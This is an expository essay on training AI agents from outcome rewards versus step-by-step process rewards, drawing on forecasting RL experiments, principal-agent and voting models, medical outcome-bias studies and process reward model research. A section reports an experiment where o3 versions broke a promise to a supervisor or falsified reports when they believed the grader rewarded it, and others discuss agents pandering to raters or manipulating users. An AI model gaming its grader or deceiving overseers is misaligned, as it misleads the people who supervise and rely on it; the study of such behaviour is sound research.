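Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much this kind of luck interferes with training. Levy trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for matching the true answer. A second treated the answer as a percentage chance and randomly replaced it with 100 or 0, so an answer of 60 became 100 in 60 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. A third rewarded only the correct format.

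Levy ran the experiment twice with different random draws. In one run, training on the random outcomes worked nearly as well as training on the true answers. In the other, the results were closer to those from training on format alone. Levy then trained models on 512 real questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using the current market price as the target. The price averages over possible outcomes, so it removes most of the luck, just as scoring a port by its chance of on-time arrival does.

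One of these small models came closer to the market prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model, but the test favoured the small model because it had been trained to predict those prices. Two runs of the arithmetic experiment are also too few to show how often random outcomes spoil training. The version of GRPO that Levy describes has an extra step that can bias forecasts, so noise may not have been the only problem.

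Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This keeps the adjustments to the model at a steady size but discards information about how large each mistake was. Suppose a model makes two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.95, for an event with a 70 per cent chance. The table shows how strongly training reinforces the overconfident forecast of 0.95.

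| Training signal for the 0.95 forecast | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the division | +0.044 | −0.206 | −0.031 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The division makes each outcome count equally, so training encourages overconfidence, because the bolder forecast is closer 70 per cent of the time. Without it, the bolder forecast's occasional large errors would outweigh its frequent small gains, and training would discourage overconfidence.

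In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for large groups. Subtracting the group's average score doesn't change the expected direction of training. Dividing by the standard deviation does change it, unless the scores vary equally whichever outcome occurs. By their formula, a model whose forecasts cluster closely around the correct 70 per cent would move towards about 84 per cent, and the target would keep rising as the forecasts rose. With more than two possible outcomes, the division can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability to the wrong outcome.

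The effect also appears in practice. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on resolved Polymarket questions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With standard GRPO, 39.3 per cent of its forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, and many were exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Without the division, only 7.9 per cent were that extreme, although the model sometimes produced gibberish. When Ye and colleagues made the same change, their model's probabilities improved, but it picked the correct outcome about as often as before, so a developer who checked only how often the top forecast came true would have missed the bias.

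Ranking forecasts by how close they came to the outcome carries the same risk. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a model on pairs of its own forecasts ranked this way. In the example above, the overconfident forecast would rank higher in 70 per cent of such pairs.

With suitable methods, models do learn from noisy outcomes. The best system that Turtel and colleagues trained, which averaged seven forecasts, scored 0.190 on 1,265 new questions. It beat the original model (0.215) and OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202), but the market's prices did better, at 0.151. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues later improved another model's Brier score by 27 per cent using only real outcomes (*Future-as-Label*, 2026).

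Ye and colleagues also trained their model to search for evidence and to forecast the same event on several dates. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. On the multi-outcome scale they used, giving every outcome equal probability scores 0.771. The training set had 3,965 forecasting tasks but only 1,028 events. Forecasts of the same event are scored against the same outcome, so the extra dates gave the model more practice at handling evidence but did little to average out luck.

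Luck averages out over more events, and collecting them is becoming easier. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 new questions a day and trains the model as the answers come in. Few tasks other than forecasting produce so many independent results.

More events won't necessarily solve the credit assignment problem. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), outcome-only rewards may also teach a model, in some set-ups, to rely on how often similar events happen instead of examining the specific case.

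### Whether results reveal which steps were good

Everything that happens after an early step adds luck to the result used to judge that step. Theorists disagree about how much harder this makes learning from results than learning from scores for each step.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the optimistic answer. They consider a developer who has a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with only a total score. The developer finds the step scores that best add up to the recorded totals, then trains a new agent on them. Using these estimated scores misjudges an agent's average total by at most about

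constant × *H*^1.5 × √(*C* × log *R* / *n*)

where *H* is the number of steps, *R* is the number of scoring rules the developer considers and *n* is the number of recorded attempts. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new agent takes an action in some situation and how often the recorded agent did. The formula leaves out a small term for the desired level of confidence.

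The method can separate the effect of the port choice from the effect of the paperwork if the records include each port with both good and bad paperwork. A good port choice followed by bad paperwork gives the same total as the reverse, but only one explanation fits all the totals. Coverage ensures that the records contain enough combinations of port and paperwork.

Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from results is no harder than learning from step scores, apart from factors that grow as a fixed power of the number of steps. By their formula, a task with ten times as many steps needs 1,000 times as many records for the same guarantee, if coverage stays equal. This is a worst case, and longer tasks also need more data when every step has a score.

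The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the step scores, that the true scoring rule is among those the developer considers, and that coverage is good. Of these, the coverage assumption is the most doubtful for language models. If a situation includes everything the model has written so far, two attempts almost never pass through the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage then has to hold for whole attempts. If a new agent is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each step of a particular 50-step attempt, it is about 9,000 times as likely to produce the whole attempt.

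A developer who can restart a task from any point can also run it to the end many times from there, average the results, and score a step by how much it improved on the agent's usual behaviour. Jia and colleagues prove that training on accurate scores of this kind leads to the same best agent as training on the true rewards. These scores are the skill part of Pan and Schölkopf's equation, and averaging over many endings removes the luck.

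Results can be a poor guide even in short tasks if the agent has to explore for itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that agents can often learn efficiently from results alone. But it also gives an example of a two-step task, whose scoring rule contains *d* unknown numbers, where an agent that sees only the total score needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with *d*. If the agent sees a score for each step, the number grows only as *d*².

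The pessimistic answer comes from *The Critical Horizon*. It assumes that each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, so that at most a fraction η of the evidence survives each step. If Δ² is the strength of the evidence at the step itself, the number of results needed to tell whether the step was good is at least about

1 / (η^(steps remaining) × Δ²)

With η at 0.9 and Δ² at 0.1, a million results are enough to judge steps up to about 110 from the end. With η at 0.7, they are enough only for steps up to 32 from the end. Doubling the number of results extends the range by fewer than seven steps in the first case and fewer than two in the second. Repeating the task from the same point helps only up to a limit if the results are correlated. When the correlation is 0.1, even unlimited repeats give no more information than ten independent ones.

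The two theories don't contradict each other. According to *The Critical Horizon*, coverage in its setting gets exponentially worse as tasks get longer, so the favourable theorem guarantees little for long tasks. The pessimistic bound applies to a judge who uses only the final results. If the records show recognisable intermediate stages, a developer can estimate how each stage affects the next and combine the estimates, which may need far fewer attempts.

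The steps that can't be judged from results also matter less than the exponential formula suggests. Under the same assumptions, a step too early to be judged from a million results changes the chance of success by less than 0.05 percentage points, because the later steps are so unreliable. If each later step has a 10 per cent chance of ruining the attempt, η is 0.9, and a million results are enough to judge the last 110 or so steps. If the chance is 1 per cent, η is 0.99, and they are enough to judge the last 1,150 or so. An agent can therefore learn the earlier steps from results more easily if it first learns to do the last ones reliably.

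### Agents that learn what their grader rewards

The agent described so far responds only to scores it has already received. An agent that can predict how its grader will react may exploit the grader's mistakes in situations the agent did not encounter in training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models from OpenAI and others behave this way. A model that acts to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that acts to fulfil its developers' intentions when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two, the researchers gave models false beliefs by training them on invented documents. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and the developers or users wanted the opposite, trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed, and compared the two copies'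 behaviour.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
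| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. In coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's preferred style more often. The model had not simply become more obedient to everyone, because its behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when neither side in the conflict was the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports the same pattern in a second honesty test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

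These experiments did not involve luck, and the grader described in the documents was an automated process. The models also learned from the documents what the grader rewarded, whereas an agent would have to work out for itself that human raters favour lucky results. But the experiments do show that reinforcement learning can produce models that act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. Theories in which incumbents anticipate how voters will react may therefore apply to AI agents more closely than the basic training method suggests.

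Governments gain more votes from disaster relief than from preparedness, and an agent that understood its raters might likewise prefer fixing a visible problem to quietly preventing one. It might also gamble whenever it expected a rater to approve only spectacular results. Collecting more ratings would not correct either habit, because the raters' errors are systematic and more ratings would give the agent more opportunities to learn the pattern.

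## Judging actions instead of results: models and evidence from people

If raters reward luck, an obvious remedy is to have them score the agent's actions instead of the results. A rater who reads that the agent compared two ports and chose the safer one doesn't need to know about the storm. But economists have found that watching an expert's actions can make the expert perform worse. Experiments on doctors, voters and forecasters also show that knowing the result influences how judges rate the steps, and that judges don't always know which steps are good.

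### An expert who wants to look able

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who cares only about reputation, meaning a judge's estimate of the chance that the expert is able. The expert receives private information about the state of the world, then chooses between two actions, one of which will succeed. Neither the expert nor the judge knows whether the expert is able.

Seeing consequences helps the judge. Able experts succeed more often, so success improves an expert's reputation. If the judge assesses experts only by their success, they do best by using their private information. This incentive can disappear if the judge also sees the action.

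Prat's numerical example also applies to shipments. Suppose the usual port has an even chance of closing, and rerouting is right only if it closes. Half of all agents are able. An able agent always gets a warning when the port will close, but also gets a false warning half the time when it will stay open. A poor agent gets a warning half the time in either case. Agents that act on their information choose correctly five times in eight.

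The table shows what a judge should conclude about an agent, if the judge expects agents to act on their information.

| What the judge sees | Chance that the agent is able |
| --- | --- |
| Success, choice hidden | 60% |
| Failure, choice hidden | 33% |
| Agent rerouted, port closed | 67% |
| Agent rerouted, port stayed open | 50% |
| Agent kept to the usual port, port stayed open | 50% |
| Agent kept to the usual port, port closed | 0% |

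(Prat gives 40 per cent for a failure with the choice hidden, but Bayes' rule gives 33. The argument works with either figure.)

Suppose an agent gets no warning. The usual port has a two-thirds chance of staying open, so the agent should keep to it. If the judge can't see the choice, keeping to the port gives the agent an average reputation of 51 per cent, compared with 42 for rerouting. If the judge can see the choice, keeping to the port gives only 33 per cent and rerouting gives 56. The agent therefore ignores good information and reroutes, because only a poor agent ever misses a closure.

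Once every agent always reroutes, the success rate falls from 62.5 to 50 per cent. The judge also learns nothing about which agents are able, because able and poor agents now act the same way.

This happens because able agents in the example are better only at spotting closures. If they were also good at recognising when a port will stay open, keeping to that port would look less incompetent. By Prat's formula, agents use their information again once able ones get false warnings no more than a quarter of the time. The judge then gains from seeing the choice, because agents behave as well as before and their choices give better evidence of who is able.

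A judge who wants to avoid seeing the choice has to commit to this in advance, because looking is always tempting afterwards. Voters can't easily make such a commitment, but a developer can leave the choice out of what raters see.

Prat cites a comparison of US investment funds as evidence. Pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professional investors watched them closely and managers explained their strategy in person. Mutual fund investors typically looked only at yearly returns. The pattern fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so it is weak support.

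Prat's expert anticipates the judge's reaction, but an AI agent could learn to conform without anticipating it. If raters scored agents by how able they looked, rerouting without a warning would score 56 on average and keeping to the usual port would score 33, so training would make unnecessary rerouting more common.

Unlike Prat's judge, a developer can record the information the agent had and show it to the rater. A rater who knows there was no warning can see that keeping to the usual port was right. This works only if the rater scores the decision, because a rater asked how able the agent seems would still take a warning as a sign of ability.

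### Popular choices and the burden of proof

Politicians can also pander, which Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts defined in 2001 as adopting a policy that voters think is best for them while knowing that another would be better. Snyder (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives the example of Earl Warren, the governor of California, who faced a difficult re-election in 1950. Warren proposed that every state employee swear an oath of loyalty, seven months after denouncing a similar oath for university staff. His later writings show that he knew the law was probably useless and went against the spirit of the First Amendment.

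In a later model by Scott Ashworth and Shotts, voters re-elect an incumbent who made a popular choice unless they learn it was wrong, but re-elect one who made an unpopular choice only if they learn it was right. Suppose voters learn whether the choice was right before the election with probability *q*. An incumbent who knowingly makes a popular mistake is then re-elected with probability 1 − *q*, and one who makes a sound but unpopular choice is re-elected with probability *q*. If *q* is less than one half, the popular mistake gives the incumbent a better chance of re-election.

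Expert commentary usually makes pandering less attractive to politicians, but it can have the opposite effect if commentators are sometimes wrong. A politician may then avoid a sound but unpopular policy for fear that commentators will mistakenly attack it. Similarly, a reviewer that sometimes flags unusual but sensible steps could discourage an AI agent from taking them.

Pandering is not inevitable. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts found conditions in which choosing an unpopular policy that serves the public raises the incumbent's chance of re-election. They also found conditions in which elections encourage a policy that is both unpopular and harmful.

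*An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (Woon, 2014) tested pandering in the laboratory. One participant played a politician who knew which of two policies was correct. Another played a voter who knew only which was more often correct, and who saw the politician's choice but not its result. Most politicians shared the voter's interests, but some wanted the wrong policy. The theory predicts that voters will re-elect only politicians who choose the policy that is usually correct, and that all politicians will therefore choose it.

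Voters were more likely to re-elect politicians who made the popular choice, but they also favoured incumbents in general, which weakened the incentive to make that choice. Most politicians ignored the incentive and followed their own policy interests, even though this lowered their expected earnings. Only a few exploited the voters' tendency to reward the popular choice.

The politicians' restraint is not very reassuring about AI agents, which can learn to pander from their scores without working out that pandering raises them. For training, it matters more that the voters created the incentive to pander.

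Participants could also choose how to make decisions. They tended to prefer elections or a direct vote on the policy over an official whom nobody could remove, even though the official would have earned them more on average. Developers may be similarly reluctant to give up the chance to judge an agent, even when their judgements make it worse.

### What a score leaves out

A list of steps to score is rarely complete. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) study workers who divide their time between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Rewarding the measurable tasks draws time away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may teach basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

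In their model, the harder it is to measure one task, the less an employer should reward another task that competes with it for the worker's time. A fixed wage can be best even when good measures exist for part of the job. This argument for weak incentives, unlike Holmström's earlier one, doesn't depend on workers disliking risk, so it could apply to any agent with limited time or steps.

If raters give a shipping agent points for checking the forecast, filling in the customs form and explaining its choice, it will learn to do these things reliably. But it could spend so many steps on them that it stops looking for a third port, because looking earns no points. The arrival time is a noisier measure, but it reflects everything that affected the delay, including actions nobody thought to list. Results are incomplete too, since the arrival time doesn't show whether the agent overpaid.

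Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and giving another worker the rest. A developer could train one agent to complete customs forms, with a strict score for each step, and another to choose ports, with a score based on average results.

### Identical care, different injuries

Showing raters the steps doesn't stop them from using the result if they know it. Baron and Hershey found this among students, and doctors who review other doctors' work make the same mistake.

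Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. The researchers wrote a second version of each case with the same care but a different injury. Patients who had recovered in the original now had a plausible permanent injury, and those with a permanent injury now recovered. The researchers divided the two sets of cases at random among the reviewers.

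Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

Some of this difference could be reasonable, since raters may have taken a permanent injury as a sign of a mistake that the summary left out. But the summaries were standardised, and differences of around 30 points are large for a fact that adds so little information about the care. The experiment also compared only bad outcomes with worse ones, and ratings might differ even more between a success and a failure.

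According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a large project on malpractice claims, begun in 1985, relied on independent reviewers to find out how often substandard care had contributed to injuries. If severe injuries make care look worse to reviewers, such a project will overstate how much bad care contributes to those injuries.

Checking whether reviewers agree would not reveal this bias, because reviewers who all read about the same injury can all be biased in the same direction. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports and agreed far more than chance would produce on whether the care was appropriate. Their experience and type of practice made no apparent difference. A developer who measures the quality of ratings by how often raters agree could miss the same bias. A better test would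 be to swap the results in some records, as Caplan and colleagues did, and see whether the scores change.

The simplest protection is outcome-blind review, in which the rater scores the steps without knowing how the task ended. Deleting the last line of the record may not be enough, because a customer's complaint or an emergency call to the port would also reveal the result. The developer would have to end the record at the decision being scored. The informativeness principle implies that this removes no useful information, as long as the record contains everything the agent knew.

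Hiding results has another drawback. In Prat's model, only the fear of failure deters an expert from conforming, so an expert whose judge never saw consequences could always conform and look able. Showing the judge actions is therefore safer when the judge is more likely to see consequences too. Consistent with this, many governments release the papers behind a decision only once the public can start to see its effects.

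A developer can keep both protections by using two scores. Raters would score the steps without seeing the result, and a program would score the result separately. The AI would still have an incentive to avoid failure, but the result could not influence the raters' judgement of the steps.

### Knowing whose job it was

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo tested whether information about officials' duties improves judgement. According to START, a research consortium that lists the data, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults online in May 2006. Respondents ranked seven public officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and damage. Some saw the officials' parties, some their job titles, and some both.

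Party labels led people to blame officials of the other party, while job titles led them to make more principled judgements based on what each official was responsible for. The experiment divided 397 people among several versions, so it could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

In a separate analysis of the job titles, *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (Malhotra, 2008) found that Republicans and Democrats shifted their blame in the same direction. This is encouraging because the two groups hold very different general views of what the federal government should do, and the titles could easily have increased their disagreement.

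Knowing the facts doesn't always have this effect. In surveys taken over several weeks of Donald Trump's presidency, supporters of both parties changed their perceptions of events in the same direction and by similar amounts. But on a scale from 0 to 1, Democrats' blame of Trump rose by 0.044 a week and Republicans' by 0.016. People who agree about what happened may still disagree about who is responsible.

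The Katrina respondents were told only each official's job, not what the official had done. Even this information helped, and a developer could easily give raters the same when several AI agents work on a task. A rater who knows that one agent chooses ports and another books lorries is less likely to blame the first for a missing lorry.

Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2014), in *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution*, argue that party labels can be useful when people evaluate policies but are likely to distort judgements of performance in a crisis. The name of the company that made an agent could similarly influence a rater who likes or dislikes the company, so developers should hide it from raters.

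### Forecasters judged on method or accuracy

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people have to justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where they answer only for results. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes two opposite errors that either system might encourage or prevent: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them.

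Most earlier research favoured process accountability over outcome accountability. People who had to answer for results became more likely to stick with failing investments and thought in less complex ways. But these experiments were usually short, and in most of them a good method led fairly reliably to a good result. A forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015 tested both kinds of accountability for longer, on questions where luck mattered.

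The tournament's 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Except for a separate comparison group, the organisers gave all participants the same training in good forecasting methods, then randomly assigned them to one of three scoring systems.

- **Outcome:** participants received a score for accuracy whenever an event was decided.
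- **Process:** participants received a monthly score for their methods. Half of it came from their activity, such as how often they updated their forecasts and how many links they cited. The other half came from trained raters, who judged how useful their written reasons were and how well they applied the training.
- **Hybrid:** accuracy and method counted equally.

The organisers then averaged the forecasts in each group and calculated Brier scores. They used a version in which 0 is perfect and a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.5, twice the usual figure.

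| Scoring system | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome | 0.28 |
| Hybrid | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

The gap between the outcome and process groups was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. It was weaker for individual forecasters, at 0.018 points, and disappeared on another measure of accuracy. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, but those scored on outcomes did better on later ones, as expected if they were learning from their results. Individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group.

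Outcome bias can't explain why scoring people on process produced less accurate forecasts than scoring them directly on accuracy. Raters read the written reasons while the questions were still open, so they didn't know the results. The organisers also used evidence to choose which activities to reward, picking those that had correlated with accurate forecasts in the previous three years.

One possible reason is that a habit can be a sign of good forecasting without causing it. People who care about a question may cite more links because they have read more, but rewarding links won't necessarily make anyone read more carefully. In every group, participants who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate, yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. Simple gaming is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since participants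 didn't know exactly which activities counted.

Participants scored on process made worse forecasts than those scored on outcomes, but their written reasons were more useful to readers. Raters changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6 per cent of the process group's comments, compared with 8.2 per cent of the outcome group's. These changes usually made the raters' forecasts more accurate, by about the same amount whichever group had written the comment.

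The comparison does not settle which system is better, because the organisers tried only one version of each. The outcome group also received scores about three times a month and the process group only once a month, so the outcome group may have benefited from faster feedback. Another group received no feedback and scored 0.41, but the organisers recruited it separately, so its score is weak evidence for the value of accountability itself.

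The tournament was also unusually well suited to learning from results, because participants could forecast more than a hundred events with clear outcomes. Accountability may not help under other conditions. In the experiments reported in *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), it generally did not improve performance on tasks with a large element of chance, and sometimes made it worse.

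A developer who wants to score an agent's steps should therefore test whether those steps improve results. For example, the developer could simulate a large set of shipments, making the agent take a step in a random half of them and skip it in the rest. The developer should repeat the test after training, because an agent that has learned to earn points for checking the forecast may stop using the information in it.

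## Training AI on its steps or on its results: the experiments

Most experiments that compare scoring an AI's steps with scoring its results use mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. They measured the final-answer error, which is the share of problems the model got wrong, and the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found a mistake in the reasoning. In one such solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks. A right answer from wrong reasoning is a form of luck, because the model gets credit for a result that its work didn't justify.

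For each problem, the model gave either the most common answer among its 96 attempts or the one that a reward model favoured.

| Training | Choice among attempts | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
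| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores from a reward model trained on answers | Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Models rewarded for right answers got almost as many answers right as models trained to imitate complete human solutions, and training them required far less human writing. But more of the rewarded models' right answers came from faulty reasoning.

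The trace errors are rough estimates because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent figure would be 7.9 per cent if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7 per cent if one was enough. If people disagree this much about grade-school arithmetic, they will probably disagree more about whether an agent chose the right port.

The reward model trained only on final answers also identified correct steps fairly well. Its assessments matched human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. Training the language model on this reward model's scores, instead of directly on right answers, cut the trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent.

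Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison on harder, competition-level problems with about 80 times as many step labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers trained a reward model based on GPT-4 on these labels, then used it to choose the best of many attempted solutions to each of 500 test problems. It chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of them.

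"Let's Verify Step by Step" also tested its reward models on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams that were too recent for the models to have seen. The reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for one trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer. The scores weren't used to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment measures how well the reward models choose solutions, but not what a model would learn from their scores.

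The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison was unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models and identical solutions, using the large step-trained reward model in place of human labellers. They trained some small reward models on its labels for each step, some on its single label for the whole solution, and some on an automatic check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels performed best, and those trained on the answer check performed worst.

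This design separates two benefits of judging steps. When the large model judges a whole solution, it can reject one that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, which an answer check can't do. Its advantage over the answer check therefore comes from removing luck. Step labels have a further advantage because they show where the first mistake is, which helps with credit assignment. Lightman and colleagues think this second benefit explains why step labels did so well. A developer may see less improvement in a task full of luck, because much of the improvement in mathematics came from locating mistakes rather than from removing luck.

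Lightman and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why the two studies seem to disagree about whether step labels produce more right answers. In their data, a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of answer labels, which is the comparison the earlier study made. Larger numbers of step labels work better than answer labels.

### What mathematics leaves out

In mathematics, bad reasoning can reach a right answer by luck, but correct reasoning can't reach a wrong one. These experiments therefore test whether judging steps removes undeserved credit, but not whether it removes undeserved blame, such as the blame the shipping agent gets after the storm or incumbents get after a drought.

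Lightman and colleagues gave the people labelling the steps the correct final answer, and about 86 per cent of the labelled solutions ended in a wrong one. Giving labellers the answer was reasonable because a wrong answer in mathematics proves that there is a mistake somewhere. A shipment, however, can be late without anyone having made a mistake. Raters who know that the goods were late may search the record for a mistake that isn't there, much as the anaesthetists judged identical care more harshly when the injury was worse.

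Uesato and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other tasks. Mistakes in mathematics usually spoil the answer, so rewarding right answers also tends to improve the reasoning. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the result, as when an assistant gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. The paper recommends outcome-based feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process-based feedback otherwise. An arrival time is reliable but incomplete, since it leaves out the cost of the journey and anything the agent did to hide a problem.

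Research on process supervision has been slow to move beyond mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) called it an open question whether its benefits would extend to fields such as medicine and law, where errors are less clear-cut. *PRO-Step* (September 2026) found that research was still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic alone can settle whether a step is correct.

Programs can also check some steps outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes checks that follow from the definition of each operation, so they require no human labels. Such a check could reject a customs form that lacks a weight, but it couldn't detect that the agent had chosen an unsuitable port.

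### Mixing the two rewards in a small model

Programs that check answers have since become a standard source of rewards, and most of this work rewards only the final answer. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested the alternatives on a very small model with half a billion parameters, again using grade-school problems. They combined two scores:

reward = *λ* × step score + (1 − *λ*) × answer score

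The step score is the share of the model's steps that match calculations in a reference solution. The answer score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the results on 1,319 test problems. It also shows the share of solutions with coherent reasoning in a separate check of 45 problems.

| Weight on steps (*λ*) | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% | 22% |
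| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0 (answers only) | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only steps produced the most correct answers, ten percentage points more than rewarding only answers. In the paper's results it also produced the least valid reasoning, although the abstract describes that reasoning as more valid. The difference in validity, between 22 and 40 per cent, is ten solutions against eighteen out of 45, so it could still be due to chance.

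The step-trained model also wrote the longest solutions, sometimes repeating steps or digressing before returning to the right calculation. Palandye and colleagues had included a penalty for excessive length, but it evidently didn't prevent this. The forecasting tournament gives similar reason for caution, since the people scored on their methods made the least accurate forecasts of the three groups.

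When a score for steps was combined with a score for answers, a small weight on answers seemed to help the reasoning, but putting most of the weight on answers gave fewer right answers than either score alone. A developer therefore can't assume that every mixture of the two is a safe compromise.

A developer releasing a product couldn't use this step score, because it requires a reference solution. The score also partly rewards the result, because the last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the answer.

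### Step labels that come from later success

To avoid paying people for step labels, developers often have a language model complete a partly finished solution several times and count the successes:

estimated value of a step = completions that reach the right answer / completions tried

The Math-Shepherd method made this approach popular. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 completions but no human labour. However, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that the labels remain tied to the final target. They look like process supervision, but the information in them comes from outcomes.

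Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared reward models trained on three kinds of label. They tested how well each model found the first mistake in a solution, scored out of 100, and how often it picked a right answer from eight attempts.

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first mistake | Picking a right answer |
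| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success of completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Verdicts of another language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The reward model trained on people's labels judged steps best, with less than a third as much data. The order is reversed in the last column, so a developer who compared the reward models only by their results would prefer the one that judged steps worst. Zhang and colleagues explain that some right answers rest on flawed reasoning, and a reward model that overlooks the flaws still gets credit for picking those answers. The differences in that column are small, and taking the most common answer did slightly better than all three models, at 66.2 per cent.

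The main problem with labels from completions is that they measure whether a particular model can succeed from a given point, not whether the last step was correct. A wrong step can be labelled correct because a strong model recovers from it, and a correct step can be labelled wrong because a weak model fails after it. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found both errors by comparing such labels with human ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also notes that the labels depend heavily on which model writes the completions.

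A common rule makes this worse by counting a step as correct if any completion succeeds. Suppose a model recovers from a certain mistake one time in ten. With eight completions, the rule counts the mistake as correct 57 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^8). With 32, it does so 97 per cent of the time, so adding completions makes the label less accurate. The rule can also mark good steps as wrong. If the model solves a hard problem only one time in twenty after a sound step, eight completions will all fail 66 per cent of the time.

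Ding and colleagues reduce these errors by allowing for the model's ability. They focus on problems the model usually solves, and divide its success rate after a step by its success rate from the start, capping the result at 1. If a model solves a problem 80 per cent of the time from the start and 60 per cent after a given step, that step scores 0.75. They also soften the labels just before the point where the solution seems to go wrong. These changes raised the score for finding mistakes from 19.9 to 59.1, even though a small model had produced the labels.

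Zhang and colleagues instead kept only the solutions for which the completions and another language model placed the first mistake in the same location. This discarded about 60 per cent of the data, but a judge trained on the rest was about as good as one trained on the other model's labels for the full set.

The case for estimating labels from later success is stronger when the task involves uncertainty. A line of algebra is right or wrong whatever happens next, but an agent's actions often have no clear standard of correctness apart from their likely consequences, so developers estimate the value of those actions from outcomes. The shipping agent's choice of port is good if it makes timely arrival likely, so the success rate of many completions is close to what a fair rater would want to know.

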